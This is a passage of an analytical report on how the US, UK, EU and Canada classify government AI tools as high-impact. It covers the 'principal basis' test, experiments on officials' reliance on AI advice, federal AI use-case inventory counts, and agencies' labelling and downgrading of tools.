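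This approach depends on people reading the records and being able to act on them. The government planned to start evaluating in summer 2025 whether the records strengthen public trust. The guidance warns departments that a record may attract media attention, so a manager who wants to avoid attention still has a motive to decide that the tool needs no record.

### Tools that leave no trace

If a department decides that a tool is out of scope, it publishes neither a record of the tool nor the decision. Each department lists its own tools, usually under a single named official, and the policy does not require it to publish the list. A reader who finds no record on GOV.UK therefore cannot tell whether the department judged the tool out of scope, considered it too secret to mention, is late in publishing the record, or doesn't use such a tool.

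The American and European systems do better on this point, because American determinations and European exemptions leave at least a limited public record that a journalist can start from. The UK could do the same with little effort by having each department list the tools it has considered and ruled out, with a one-line explanation for each.

Critics want binding rules as well as better records. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, called for such rules in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, having found the public sector's adoption of AI opaque and unaccountable. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, reported in September that people are often unaware that AI affects them, and that the law is "patchy and confused". The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator,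 with a ban on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others. That would bring the UK closer to the European model, and departments would then have the same reasons as others under such rules to argue that their tools belong in a lighter category.

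## Is AI that only advises an official less risky?

The usual argument for putting a tool in a lighter category is that it only advises and an official decides. In the United States, a tool can lose the high-impact label on these grounds. In Europe, suppliers can use a version of this argument to claim the exemption for preparatory tasks, unless the tool profiles people. Canada includes advisory tools in its rules and scores them. British departments must publish a record of any tool that meaningfully assists a decision.

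"An official decides" can describe different arrangements. The official might form a view before seeing the AI's output, see the file and the output together, or see only the cases the AI has picked out.

### The case for a lower tier

An official who knows the rules can catch an AI's mistake before it affects anyone. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for studying chatbots that answer questions from caseworkers rather than from clients. Keeping a person involved also means that someone is accountable for the decision and can give reasons that the people affected can challenge.

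When agencies treat AI advice as high-impact, the public bears some of the burden. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, the chief information officer of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), argues that a personnel officer who tries AI risks blame for misusing it, while the benefits of faster hiring go to others. Many staff therefore don't try it, and applicants wait or take another job. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average. Starr's example of harmless advice is software that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé. The job requirements and the résumé determine whether the applicant qualifies, so the highlighting supports the decision without becoming its basis.

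### The critics' wider line

Sorelle Friedler, a computer science professor who worked in the Biden White House, thinks agencies should ask whether an AI is part of the decision-making process, rather than whether its output is a "principal basis" for the result. She told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that high-impact AI usually informs a person within a larger process, and that it can be very hard to tell whether its output is a principal basis. In her view, the current wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventories at the Brookings Institution, called the definition "extremely narrow" and said many agencies had cited it to explain why a use presumed to be high-impact was not.

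The phrase "principal basis" predates the Trump administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces much of the 2024 memorandum to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House paper that Friedler helped write. The Blueprint covered systems with "the potential to meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to services. OMB kept those three areas almost word for word in 2024 but required the output to be a principal basis for a decision. Friedler also contributed to that memorandum, so she is criticising wording from a policy she worked on. The 2024 presumption for tools that significantly influenced a listed activity partly offset the narrower wording.

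OMB agrees with much of what the critics believe about risk. In M-25-21's section on how risks arise, it includes the risk of a bad outcome whether the AI "merely informs" a decision or fully automates it, with or without human oversight. It also includes cases where a decision is hard to notice, such as when software "silently declines to take an action", and cases where the people involved do not know how much the AI influenced them. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB allows a use to be found high-impact with or without human oversight. But it never makes these risks a test for the high-impact label, so an agency can agree that its tool carries all of them and still find that the output is not a principal basis for a decision.

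OMB therefore holds that some risky advice doesn't justify the full set of duties, which is reasonable if officials are good at resisting bad advice.

Friedler's question is easier to answer than OMB's, because a reviewer could settle most cases from a diagram of the office's workflow, without knowing how staff behave. But using it would also bring in search tools and note-taking software, and under the American rules each would then need an impact assessment and an independent review. Canada's graded duties reduce this problem, but OMB has only one demanding tier. It would therefore need a list of minor uses to exclude, and agencies would then argue about what counts as minor.

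### Experiments with language-model advice

The experiment closest to the benefits office is by Gosciak and colleagues, who recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, based on errors that auditors had found in real cases. 31 caseworkers worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers scripted the suggestions to control how often the chatbot was right.

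| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Right 53–73% of the time | 57.1% |
| Right 80–93% of the time | 73.2% |
| Right 96–100% of the time | 76.3% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, which is a good argument against long delays for advisory tools. But on easy questions, where unaided caseworkers did best, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds. So an office cannot assume that experienced staff will catch mistakes about rules they know well.

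These caseworkers help people apply but do not decide claims, and they said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. More than a third failed an attention check. The researchers kept their answers in the analysis because caseworkers are also distracted on the job, and the results were similar without them.

Choices between job candidates often have no right answer to check against, whereas benefits questions usually do. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five applicants to interview, for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each of the 1,526 rounds, a participant had four minutes to read a job description, the résumés and, usually, an AI's recommendations. Without AI, or with a neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they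 chose that group up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no measurable difference, and even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed the bias.

The researchers made the candidates equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a visibly weaker one. A recruiter with one outstanding applicant might be more willing to reject the AI's recommendation. Still, every participant could see the full résumés and ignore the recommendations, much like an official who "reviews the file".

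People may need to find out when an AI tool was wrong before they learn to distrust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this, the first with 123 students. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model with a good record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. The researchers concluded that, without feedback, a good record made a model no more persuasive.

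Most offices give their staff little feedback on whether their decisions were right. An official may hear about a wrongful refusal if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later. Nobody reports how a rejected job applicant would have performed.

### Officials who ignore good advice

People also reject correct advice. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76.3%, but would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. On hard questions, a chatbot that was always right raised caseworkers' accuracy from 22% to 65%, so they still got about a third of these questions wrong. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation of a similar chatbot, which included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, and notes that caseworkers tended to use it less over time.

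In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people choosing a pension portfolio in an experiment received an AI's recommendation and hardly moved their choices towards it. Participants who started further from the recommendation also finished further from it, by almost as much, and adding a written rationale made no measurable difference. This result applies less directly to public agencies, because people may hold firmer views about their own pensions than an official does about a stranger's claim, and because a portfolio is partly a matter of taste.

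If staff ignore a tool, the agency can truthfully report that its output is not a principal basis for decisions. But officials who reject a lot of advice aren't necessarily good at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time, participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, though in an agency's file the override rate would look like proof of independent judgement. Participants rejected about 28% of the right recommendations and 39% of the wrong ones. Even if every override of wrong advice had led to the right answer, they would have been right about 64% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

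The researchers also compared different ways of presenting the advice. People followed correct advice more often with one presentation than with another (77.4% against 67.8%), but they also caught fewer of the AI's mistakes (35.4% against 43.8%). The presentation changed how much people deferred to the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

### What earlier research found

Before language models, researchers disagreed about whether people trust computers too much or too little. Jones and colleagues summarise two conflicting findings. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found "algorithm aversion", meaning that people trusted computers less than they should have. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found "algorithm appreciation", meaning that people trusted them too much. Several experiments also found that people relied more on systems they had seen to be accurate or had heard were accurate.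 Automation bias is a related tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it.

Much of this older work used a simple cue or a fixed piece of text, so it applies better to the benefits office's fraud suggestions than to a chatbot. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a model persuaded people considerably more than a bare statement of the answer. A one-word fraud flag may therefore sway officials less than an assistant that gives arguments for its answer, although American agencies would apply the same principal-basis test to both.

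Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies also disagree about whether people reduce or amplify an AI's bias. They cite a 2022 study in which people over-relied on AI less often when the task was easy. That seems to conflict with the sharp fall in caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions, though their accuracy on those questions also started higher and so had further to fall.

### The cases that nobody opens

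In most of these experiments, people considered every case the AI had judged. Many government tools instead choose which cases an official will see.

Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year and 300 of them contain a real problem. The tool flags 600 claims, 200 with a problem and 400 without. Officials review the flagged claims and pay the other 9,400 without a fraud check. In the first column of results, officials dismiss 39% of wrong flags and 28% of right ones, which are the rounded override rates from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The second column assumes much more careful officials, who dismiss 80% of wrong flags and only 5% of right ones.

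| | Officials like those in the experiment | More careful officials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags dismissed | 156 | 320 |
| Honest claimants still investigated | 244 | 80 |
| Real problems flagged but dismissed | 56 | 10 |
| Real problems never flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Total errors | 400 | 190 |

The tool would make 500 errors without human review, so review lowers the risk. It helps honest claimants most, because officials drop 156 unwarranted investigations. The tool also compares well with checking 600 claims at random, which would be expected to find only 18 of the 300 problems and would lead to investigations of 582 honest people.

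However, even careful officials cannot catch the 100 missed problems, because they never see those claims. These misses make up more than half of the errors that remain when officials are careful.

Missing a fraud costs taxpayers money. Suppose instead that the tool looks for claimants who qualify for a hardship payment but have not asked for one. With the same numbers, 300 people qualify and the tool finds 200 of them. Officials wrongly dismiss 56 of those, so 156 people go without money they are entitled to. The tool never flagged 100 of them, so no official considered their cases. The agency might describe the tool as advisory, which is fair for the 600 people it flags, but for everyone else the software alone determines the outcome. An agency could also say that it made no decision about those people, since nobody refused them anything, and that the definition of high-impact AI therefore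 does not apply.

The office could find out how much the tool misses by having officials check a random sample of unflagged claims. If the tool missed a hundred claims, checking one in ten of the unflagged claims would find about ten of them, enough for a rough estimate.

### OPM's memo on hiring

In August 2026, OPM applied the principal-basis test to hiring, one of the categories presumed to be high-impact. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), it advises that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is generally not high-impact, but only if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM explains that this review gives the decision its own justification. It adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool, and that agencies must look at what supplies the justification in practice,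 since an output can be a principal basis even when a person formally approves it.

The conditions vary by use:

| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions and announcements | The responsible official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Checking résumés against minimum qualifications | An official reviews the whole application and decides from it | Officials in practice just ratify the AI's output |
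| Recommending whom to reject or refer | The official verifies the reasons against the application | The official's recorded reasons merely repeat the AI's |
| Scoring and ranking applicants | An official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace or review how the AI reached the score |
| Checking the file before a job offer | The AI only points out administrative problems, and staff check them against the documents | The output affects a candidate's ranking or eligibility |

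OPM also takes the broader of the two readings of OMB's presumption, at least for screening and scoring. It tells agencies to treat presumed uses as high-impact until an official finds otherwise and documents the reasons for the chief AI officer. OPM consulted OMB on its assessments, but they are not official OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails where they conflict with it.

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. His main objection was to how it treated applicant evaluation. He argued that a tool's summary and recommendation will probably strongly influence who gets the job, yet the minimum practices may not apply to the tool. He also pointed out, as OPM does, that the label would not stop agencies from using such tools.

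Agencies that take the exemption no longer have to do the impact assessment, have it independently reviewed or monitor for harmful effects, but other duties remain. OPM tells agencies to verify, before launch and periodically, that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly and that AI-assisted steps are accessible to disabled applicants. Its list of checks includes no test for racial bias, which Wilson and colleagues found passing from the AI to the people using it. Discrimination law still applies, and OPM encourages agencies to use AI to look for unequal outcomes in completed hiring, though by then the agency has already rejected the applicants.

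If agencies followed OPM's conditions, they would avoid the worst version of the unopened-file problem. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an official reads only the 40 applications that the AI ranked highest. Nobody has independently reviewed the other 360, so by OPM's reasoning the use is high-impact. For checks before a job offer, OPM explicitly says that the absence of a flag cannot replace an official's certification.

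Agencies probably cannot meet these conditions and also hire as fast as OPM wants. OPM is pressing them to cut hiring time to 80 days, and an official who reads every application in full saves less time than one who reads only the summaries. AI would still save some time, since confirming a highlighted line in a résumé is quicker than finding it. But the more time an agency reports saving, the more a reviewer should ask whether officials still read the applications.

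OPM's condition that the official would have made the same decision by checking the original documents is the hardest to verify. The participants in the résumé experiment had the source documents, but as a group they reached a different result with the AI than without it. An agency could test its own officials in the same way by giving some of them a sample of applications without the AI's output and comparing their choices with those of colleagues who saw it. OPM's model text for a determination commits the agency to revisit its finding if audits show that the review is not working as documented, but it does not require such a test before an official signs.

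## Do agencies give similar uses the same label?

Two agencies can buy the same tool, label it differently and both be right, because the US test depends on how much staff rely on the tool's output. Different labels suggest a problem only if the tools are alike and people use them in the same way. The US inventories are the best source for comparing labels, because no other government has published as many labels that agencies chose for their own tools.

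### What the inventories cover

Agencies list uses they are still developing or buying, pilots, tools in full operation and, for one year, tools they have dropped. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside register built from OMB's 2025 file, has 3,611 entries. Agencies marked 1,479 of them as pre-deployment, 440 as pilots, 1,040 (fewer than a third) as deployed and 314 as retired. The other 338 have no clear stage.

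OMB's reporting rules leave out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, AI inside national security systems, and most basic and applied research. OMB does want agencies to list research meant to produce a particular application for them, or research whose AI they already use "to control or significantly influence" outcomes for individuals. In 2025, OMB dropped almost the same phrase from its high-impact presumption but kept it as a test of what to report. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the reporting also misses anything deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team Trump created in 2025.

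Academics counted agencies' AI uses before agencies had to do so themselves. In February 2020, researchers at Stanford and New York University documented 157 uses across 64 agencies, according to Coglianese and Fu (2023), who set out to build a fuller catalogue. Official counts since then have been much larger, though they have not risen steadily.

| Inventory | Agencies | Uses | Uses flagged as needing safeguards |
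|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | about 1,200 | no label yet |
| 2023 | 21 | about 700 | no label yet |
| 2024, first release | 37 | 1,757 | 227 (13%) |
| 2024, updated | 41 | 2,133 | 351 (16%) |
| 2025 | 41 | 3,611 | 445 (12%) |

The 2022 figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The 2023 total comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page by the privacy group EPIC. The apparent drop between those years probably reflects what agencies chose to count, since nothing suggests that they stopped 500 uses of AI.

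### Why the totals disagree

Two totals for 2024 are in use because the inventory grew after its first release. That release, in December 2024, listed 1,757 uses, 227 of them labelled as affecting rights or safety, according to Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, put the labelled share at about 13% in *AI in Action* (2025). By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses, 351 of them labelled.

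The Justice Department's late filing probably explains most of the difference. Its entry in the updated list shows 240 uses, 124 of them labelled. According to MeriTalk, only HHS and Veterans Affairs had more than 200 uses in the first release, so that release cannot have included all 240 of Justice's uses. Adding Justice's 124 labels to the original 227 gives 351, the updated total. The share of federal AI that officials considered risky rose from 13% to 16% in a few weeks, which could have happened without any agency changing its assessment of a tool.

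The trend depends on the starting figure. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* compares 2025 with the first release and gets growth of 105%, while Brookings compares it with the updated list and gets 69%. The share of uses with the stricter label barely changed if the starting figure is 13%, but fell by a quarter if it is 16.5%. The updated list is the better baseline because it includes the Justice Department.

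Sources also differ on the number of agencies. Government Executive counts 56 "submitting agencies" for 2025, while Brookings and AI Analytics count 41. The other 15 may have reported to OMB that they had no individual uses to list. A Washington Post analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government*, found 2,987 active uses at the 29 agencies that had posted their data at the time. OMB also encourages agencies to update their lists during the year. Its combined file dates from April 2026, so it does not include the revised inventory that Homeland Security posted in July.

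Changes in reporting can look like changes in use. NASA listed 18 uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025, but its spokesperson told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its use had changed much. NASA had started to include research and development work that it previously left out. Without NASA in either year, the federal total grew by 51% instead of 69%, and the share of high-impact uses fell less, from 16.6% to 13.9%. NASA's new way of reporting therefore accounts for about a third of the drop in that share. The Department of Energy's list also grew in 2023, when the department cited a clarification of what counted as research, then shrank, then went from 79 uses to 340.

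### Which agencies use the high-impact label

The shares in this table come from counts in AI Analytics' register for 2025 and OMB's updated list for 2024. The labels in 2024 were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting".

| Agency | High-impact uses, 2025 | All uses, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% | 63% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% | 52% |
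| Social Security Administration | 9 | 33 | 27% | 39% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% | 19% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% | 4% |
| Treasury | 4 | 129 | 3% | 4% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | under 1% | 1% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | under 1% | 0% |

Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security together account for a quarter of reported uses and 86% of the high-impact ones. Some small agencies' reports have changed a great deal from year to year. The National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, listed 16 uses in 2024 and labelled none of them. In 2025 it listed six and labelled five.

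FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that the Commerce Department and a handful of other agencies left the high-impact category out of their 2025 postings. The year before, Commerce had reported 57 uses and labelled none of them. Counting a missing category as "not high-impact" will understate the federal share of high-impact uses.

### Mission and stage as explanations

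The shares may differ simply because agencies do different work. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and pays benefits, and OMB's list of uses presumed to affect rights or safety covers both. HHS mostly funds research, regulates, and pays for care that others provide, so it should have a lower share of such uses.

Mission does not seem to explain the whole gap, though. Brookings counts 89 health and medical uses at HHS and 166 at Veterans Affairs. Both of HHS's high-impact uses verify identity, so any tools it has for diagnosing or treating patients do not carry the label. Veterans Affairs labels 215 uses high-impact, so at least 49 of them must fall outside health. Government Executive's examples from the department include a call-centre voicebot and software that detects unusual behaviour and responds automatically. Other agencies could report a similar security tool in bulk, as an everyday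 use. A hospital may have good reason to be stricter, since the software could wrongly block a device that a patient needs.

A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of the agency's AI in research, and that it had assessed three uses as possibly high-impact before deciding that they were not. That explanation is believable for NASA, but an early stage doesn't rule out the label. Veterans Affairs counts tools still in development among its high-impact uses, and both of HHS's high-impact uses are in pre-deployment.

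A fairer comparison would leave out uses that nobody would think risky, such as software that recognises dolphins. The inventories allow a rough version of this, because agencies separately mark the uses that they presumed high-impact and then determined were not. Across the government, officials removed the label from 110 uses, about one in five, and kept it on 445. FedScoop counted 46 removals and 51 high-impact uses among Homeland Security's active tools in January 2026, a removal rate of nearly half. HHS removed the label from 13 of 15.

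These rates still depend on how each agency interprets the presumption. An agency that applies it broadly and explains its exceptions will look worse in this comparison than one that applies it narrowly and has no removals to report.

### Similar tools with different labels

Comparing pairs of similar tools is better evidence than comparing the share of each agency's uses that receives a given label. Meeting transcription should be the easiest use to compare, because almost every agency could use it, but OMB lets agencies report AI that transcribes or summarises "a virtual meeting or interview" in bulk. If an agency thinks its AI notes of interviews with claimants are harmless, there is therefore no separate entry to compare with another agency's.

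Agencies mostly agree on identity checks. The General Services Administration (GSA) labels the face matching on Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, high-impact in its compliance plan. HHS gives the same label to a planned check that an adult applying to care for an unaccompanied migrant child is the same person throughout the process. Customs and Border Protection first labelled its mobile identity tool for travellers high-impact, then reversed this in July 2026 without publishing a justification, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Travellers whom the tool rejects can perhaps see an officer instead, which would be a sensible reason for the lighter label, but nobody outside the agency can tell whether it was the actual one.

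An agency's label for similar uses can change over time. According to Just Security, Homeland Security decided in 2024 that a real-time translation tool for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did not affect rights, in part because staff would not use it alone for material vital to someone's rights or benefits. The department's July 2026 inventory labels a real-time translation service for ICE, which may be the same project, high-impact. The stricter label is unexpected because the newer definition is narrower in most respects.

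Departments differ most clearly on tools that read records for staff. Veterans Affairs labels "Summarization of Clinical Data" high-impact. HHS does not give that label to a tool that extracts facts from reports about the safety of migrant children released from its care, because it considers the tool's job narrow and does not consider its output a principal basis for a decision. A Veterans Affairs spokesperson told the Washington Post that the department uses AI only as a "support tool" and leaves final decisions on care and benefits to staff. The two departments describe the human role in much the same way but choose opposite labels. The tools may differ in that a summary leaves things out while an extraction tool copies particular details, though a worried teacher's report could also lose something when software turns it into database fields.

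Agencies also gave different labels to two tools that assess applicants. ICE labeled its résumé-screening software, since retired, as high-impact. HHS plans to use a tool for the initial scoring of essays for nursing and health-service scholarships, and did not list it even as presumed high-impact. Federal hiring is on OMB's list and scholarships aren't, so a person working from the list alone could reach both answers, although the definition of high-impact covers access to education.

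The entries for these pairs are too short to settle the questions they raise. The Post found that Justice described the output of one FBI tool only as "text". Brief entries can also make a tool sound worse than it is. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) points out that predictive control of nuclear reactors is well studied and that prisons have for decades used statistics to classify prisoners, although often in biased and ineffective ways.

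### What auditors have found

GAO's 2023 audit is the broadest check on the inventories. Of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses, only five gave complete information about each use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing life-cycle stage, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. GAO still found gaps in Homeland Security's next inventory. The 2023 audit could not have covered the risk labels, because OMB did not create them until 2024.

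The inventories also omit some uses. In August 2026, the FBI's senior AI official counted 139 approved uses, more than twice the number in the bureau's public inventory, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). Some of these must be newer than the inventory, because the bureau's use of AI has been growing quickly. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) describes a similar gap at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

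Auditors have questioned a label at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans. SBA published its first inventory only in March 2026, and in May GAO told it to set up procedures for meeting the reporting rules. In September the agency's inspector general found that it had no process for identifying high-impact uses, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). The inspector general believed that a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, which was not in the inventory, was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

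Under OMB's broader reading, the inspector general has the better argument, because fraud detection is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The managers may have thought that a flag only starts an investigation. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

This disagreement is more informative than any of the agency shares, because two groups of officials judged the same tool under the same rule and reached opposite conclusions. But it is only one case, and the inspector general presumably picked it because it looked wrong.

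### Trying out the European list

The EU's fixed list was hard to apply in an early test, although a fixed list should reduce disagreement. In 2023, the German institute appliedAI used the draft AI Act to try to classify 106 AI systems that companies were using. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%.

That figure is probably too pessimistic for public agencies today. The study covered business tools, and lawmakers had not yet settled the four exemptions or the rule on profiling, which now decides many of the cases that matter to a benefits office. The Commission's draft guidelines also clarify points that the institute had to guess at. But the study shows that a published list can leave a careful reader unsure. Because one team did all the classifying, the study could measure how unclear the text was but not how often two officials would disagree.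 There will be few official classifications of public systems until the duties start in December 2027.

### How to measure agreement

A proper test would give the same cases to several officials and count how often they choose the same label. It could work like this:

1. Researchers pick a sample of use cases with plenty of borderline ones, and write a page or two on each. They describe what staff do with the output, which the inventories mostly leave out.
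2. Officials from several agencies label every case alone, without seeing one another's answers.
3. For each case they answer two questions separately, whether the output is a principal basis for a decision and whether the decision has a significant effect. This would show which half of the test causes the trouble.
4. The researchers calculate how far the officials agree beyond what chance would produce.

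The last step matters because most uses are harmless, so two officials who hardly think about the cases will still agree on most of them. A common statistic that corrects for this is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two officials each label the same 100 use cases, with these invented results:

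| | Second official: high-impact | Second official: not high-impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official: high-impact | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| First official: not high-impact | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The officials agree on 87 of the 100 cases. If each had assigned the same number of labels at random, both would have chosen "high-impact" 1.8% of the time (0.12 × 0.15) and "not high-impact" 74.8% of the time (0.88 × 0.85). Chance agreement is therefore 76.6%, and kappa is (0.87 − 0.766) ÷ (1 − 0.766), or about 0.44. People often call this moderate agreement. A claimant might call it worse, because the officials agree on only seven of the 20 cases that at least one of them thought needed safeguards.

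Now suppose the first official labels nothing and the second labels 12 cases. They agree on 88 cases, one more than before, but kappa is zero. A department that almost never uses the label could agree with most of its peers on most tools in the same way.

The sample would need to be fairly large. With 100 cases, a kappa of 0.44 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.28, a range from poor to quite good agreement. With 400 cases, the margin would halve. At ten minutes a case, 100 cases would take each official about two working days, so several groups could split a larger set. If more than two officials rated each case, researchers would use a related statistic such as Fleiss' kappa.

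Nobody appears to have published a test of whether American agencies give similar uses the same label, and OMB's reporting instructions do not call for one. The closest is a Brookings comparison that matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the uses with a rights or safety label in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Eight uses without a label in 2024 became high-impact. If the number of matched uses was close to 1,000, kappa for agreement between the two years' labels is about 0.87, which is high.

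That result only shows agencies agreeing with their own earlier labels. The same office usually filled in both forms, could copy last year's answer, and never had to label another agency's tool. The result does suggest that the 2025 change of definition did not disrupt the existing labels. However, the matched uses exclude any that an agency renamed, and those may have changed most.

Officials could agree perfectly and still give the wrong labels. If they all believe that an AI use needs no label when a human signs the decision, they will all leave the benefits office's summaries unlabelled, and kappa will be 1. To check whether the labels are right, researchers would have to visit some of the offices and measure how much staff rely on the tools.

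## Do agencies lower labels to avoid the duties?

American agencies seldom change a use's label from one year to the next, but when they do, they usually lower it. In the matched comparison by Brookings, 32 uses lost a high-risk label between 2024 and 2025 and only eight gained one. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department tools for law enforcement, while the eight included tools for health care billing and diagnosis. For more than half of the uses that lost the label, the agency said the output was not a principal basis for a decision.

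Clerical errors explain few of the lost labels. About 800 of the matched uses had no label in 2024, and eight of them (1%) gained one. Of the 207 that had a label, 32 (15%) lost it. If staff had ticked the wrong box one time in a hundred, only about two uses would have lost their labels. The other 30 losses need another explanation, such as a narrower definition, a closer look at the tool or a wish to avoid the work.

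The comparison probably misses some changes, because it can't match a tool whose name has changed. It leaves out 144 of the 351 uses that agencies labelled in 2024. Some of those may have kept the label under another name, and others may have lost it.

Some of the 110 uses that agencies marked "presumed high-impact but determined not" in 2025 were not downgrades, because the tools were new and had never carried a label. One is ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security justified the label by saying the tool only produces addresses in a standard format. An address alone does not determine whether officers act against someone, but the department's explanation does not cover how officers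 use the addresses, and the tool's full name includes the words "Targeting for Enforcement".

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was removing labels before OMB changed the rules. DHS's page *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) reports that by December 2024 its chief AI officer had removed the label from 24 uses and applied it to 40 others, a removal rate of about 38%. The rate was 47% in the inventory of January 2026. The two counts may treat inactive tools differently, which could account for a small part of the rise.

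The department gave a good example in 2024. When immigrants apply online for a work permit, software checks whether their photo is clear enough to print on a card and warns them if it is not. They can ignore the warning, and it does not affect the decision on the permit. Biometrics used for access to immigration services were on OMB's list, but this tool could hardly lead to anyone being denied a permit.

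Other determinations from that period are harder to defend. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* describes a border surveillance system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. The department found that the system did not affect rights because an agent reviews the output, although the system's purpose is to start the process of finding and detaining people. According to the article, the department first presumed that all its immigration uses of AI affected rights, then withdrew many of those labels after reading "principal basis" strictly.

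### The tools at Health and Human Services

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) labelled four uses in 2024. None of them has the label in its 2025 inventory, which came out before the April 2026 deadline, according to FedScoop.

One is a Palantir system that reads the notices Customs and Border Protection must send when it separates a child from a parent. The notices arrive as free text, sometimes missing required facts, and staff used to track them by hand and inconsistently. The software extracts the facts so that staff can search them and request any that are missing. HHS marked the tool as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, because it only extracts data and its output is not a principal basis for a decision. That is a fair description of what the software does, although an error in a parent's details could matter a great deal to the child.

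Another tool dealt with reports about the safety of children HHS had released from its care. In 2024, HHS planned to have the software recommend which reports staff should handle first. A very similar 2025 entry, under a new title, covers only extracting facts and checking that forms are complete. If HHS gave up the ranking, dropping the label was a sensible correction. If it changed only the description, the software may still affect which of the hundreds of daily reports staff read first. The Brookings comparison would have missed this change because the title was new.

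The remaining two tools help review applications for nursing scholarships. Both were still in development, so HHS had no tool in use that it needed to make compliant by April.

HHS did not answer FedScoop's repeated questions, and neither did Palantir. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology wondered whether the department's reading of the definition was faithful or "opportunistic", and complained that its justifications were only two sentences long. FedScoop noted that the published information does not establish whether HHS misclassified anything.

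### Changes around the deadline

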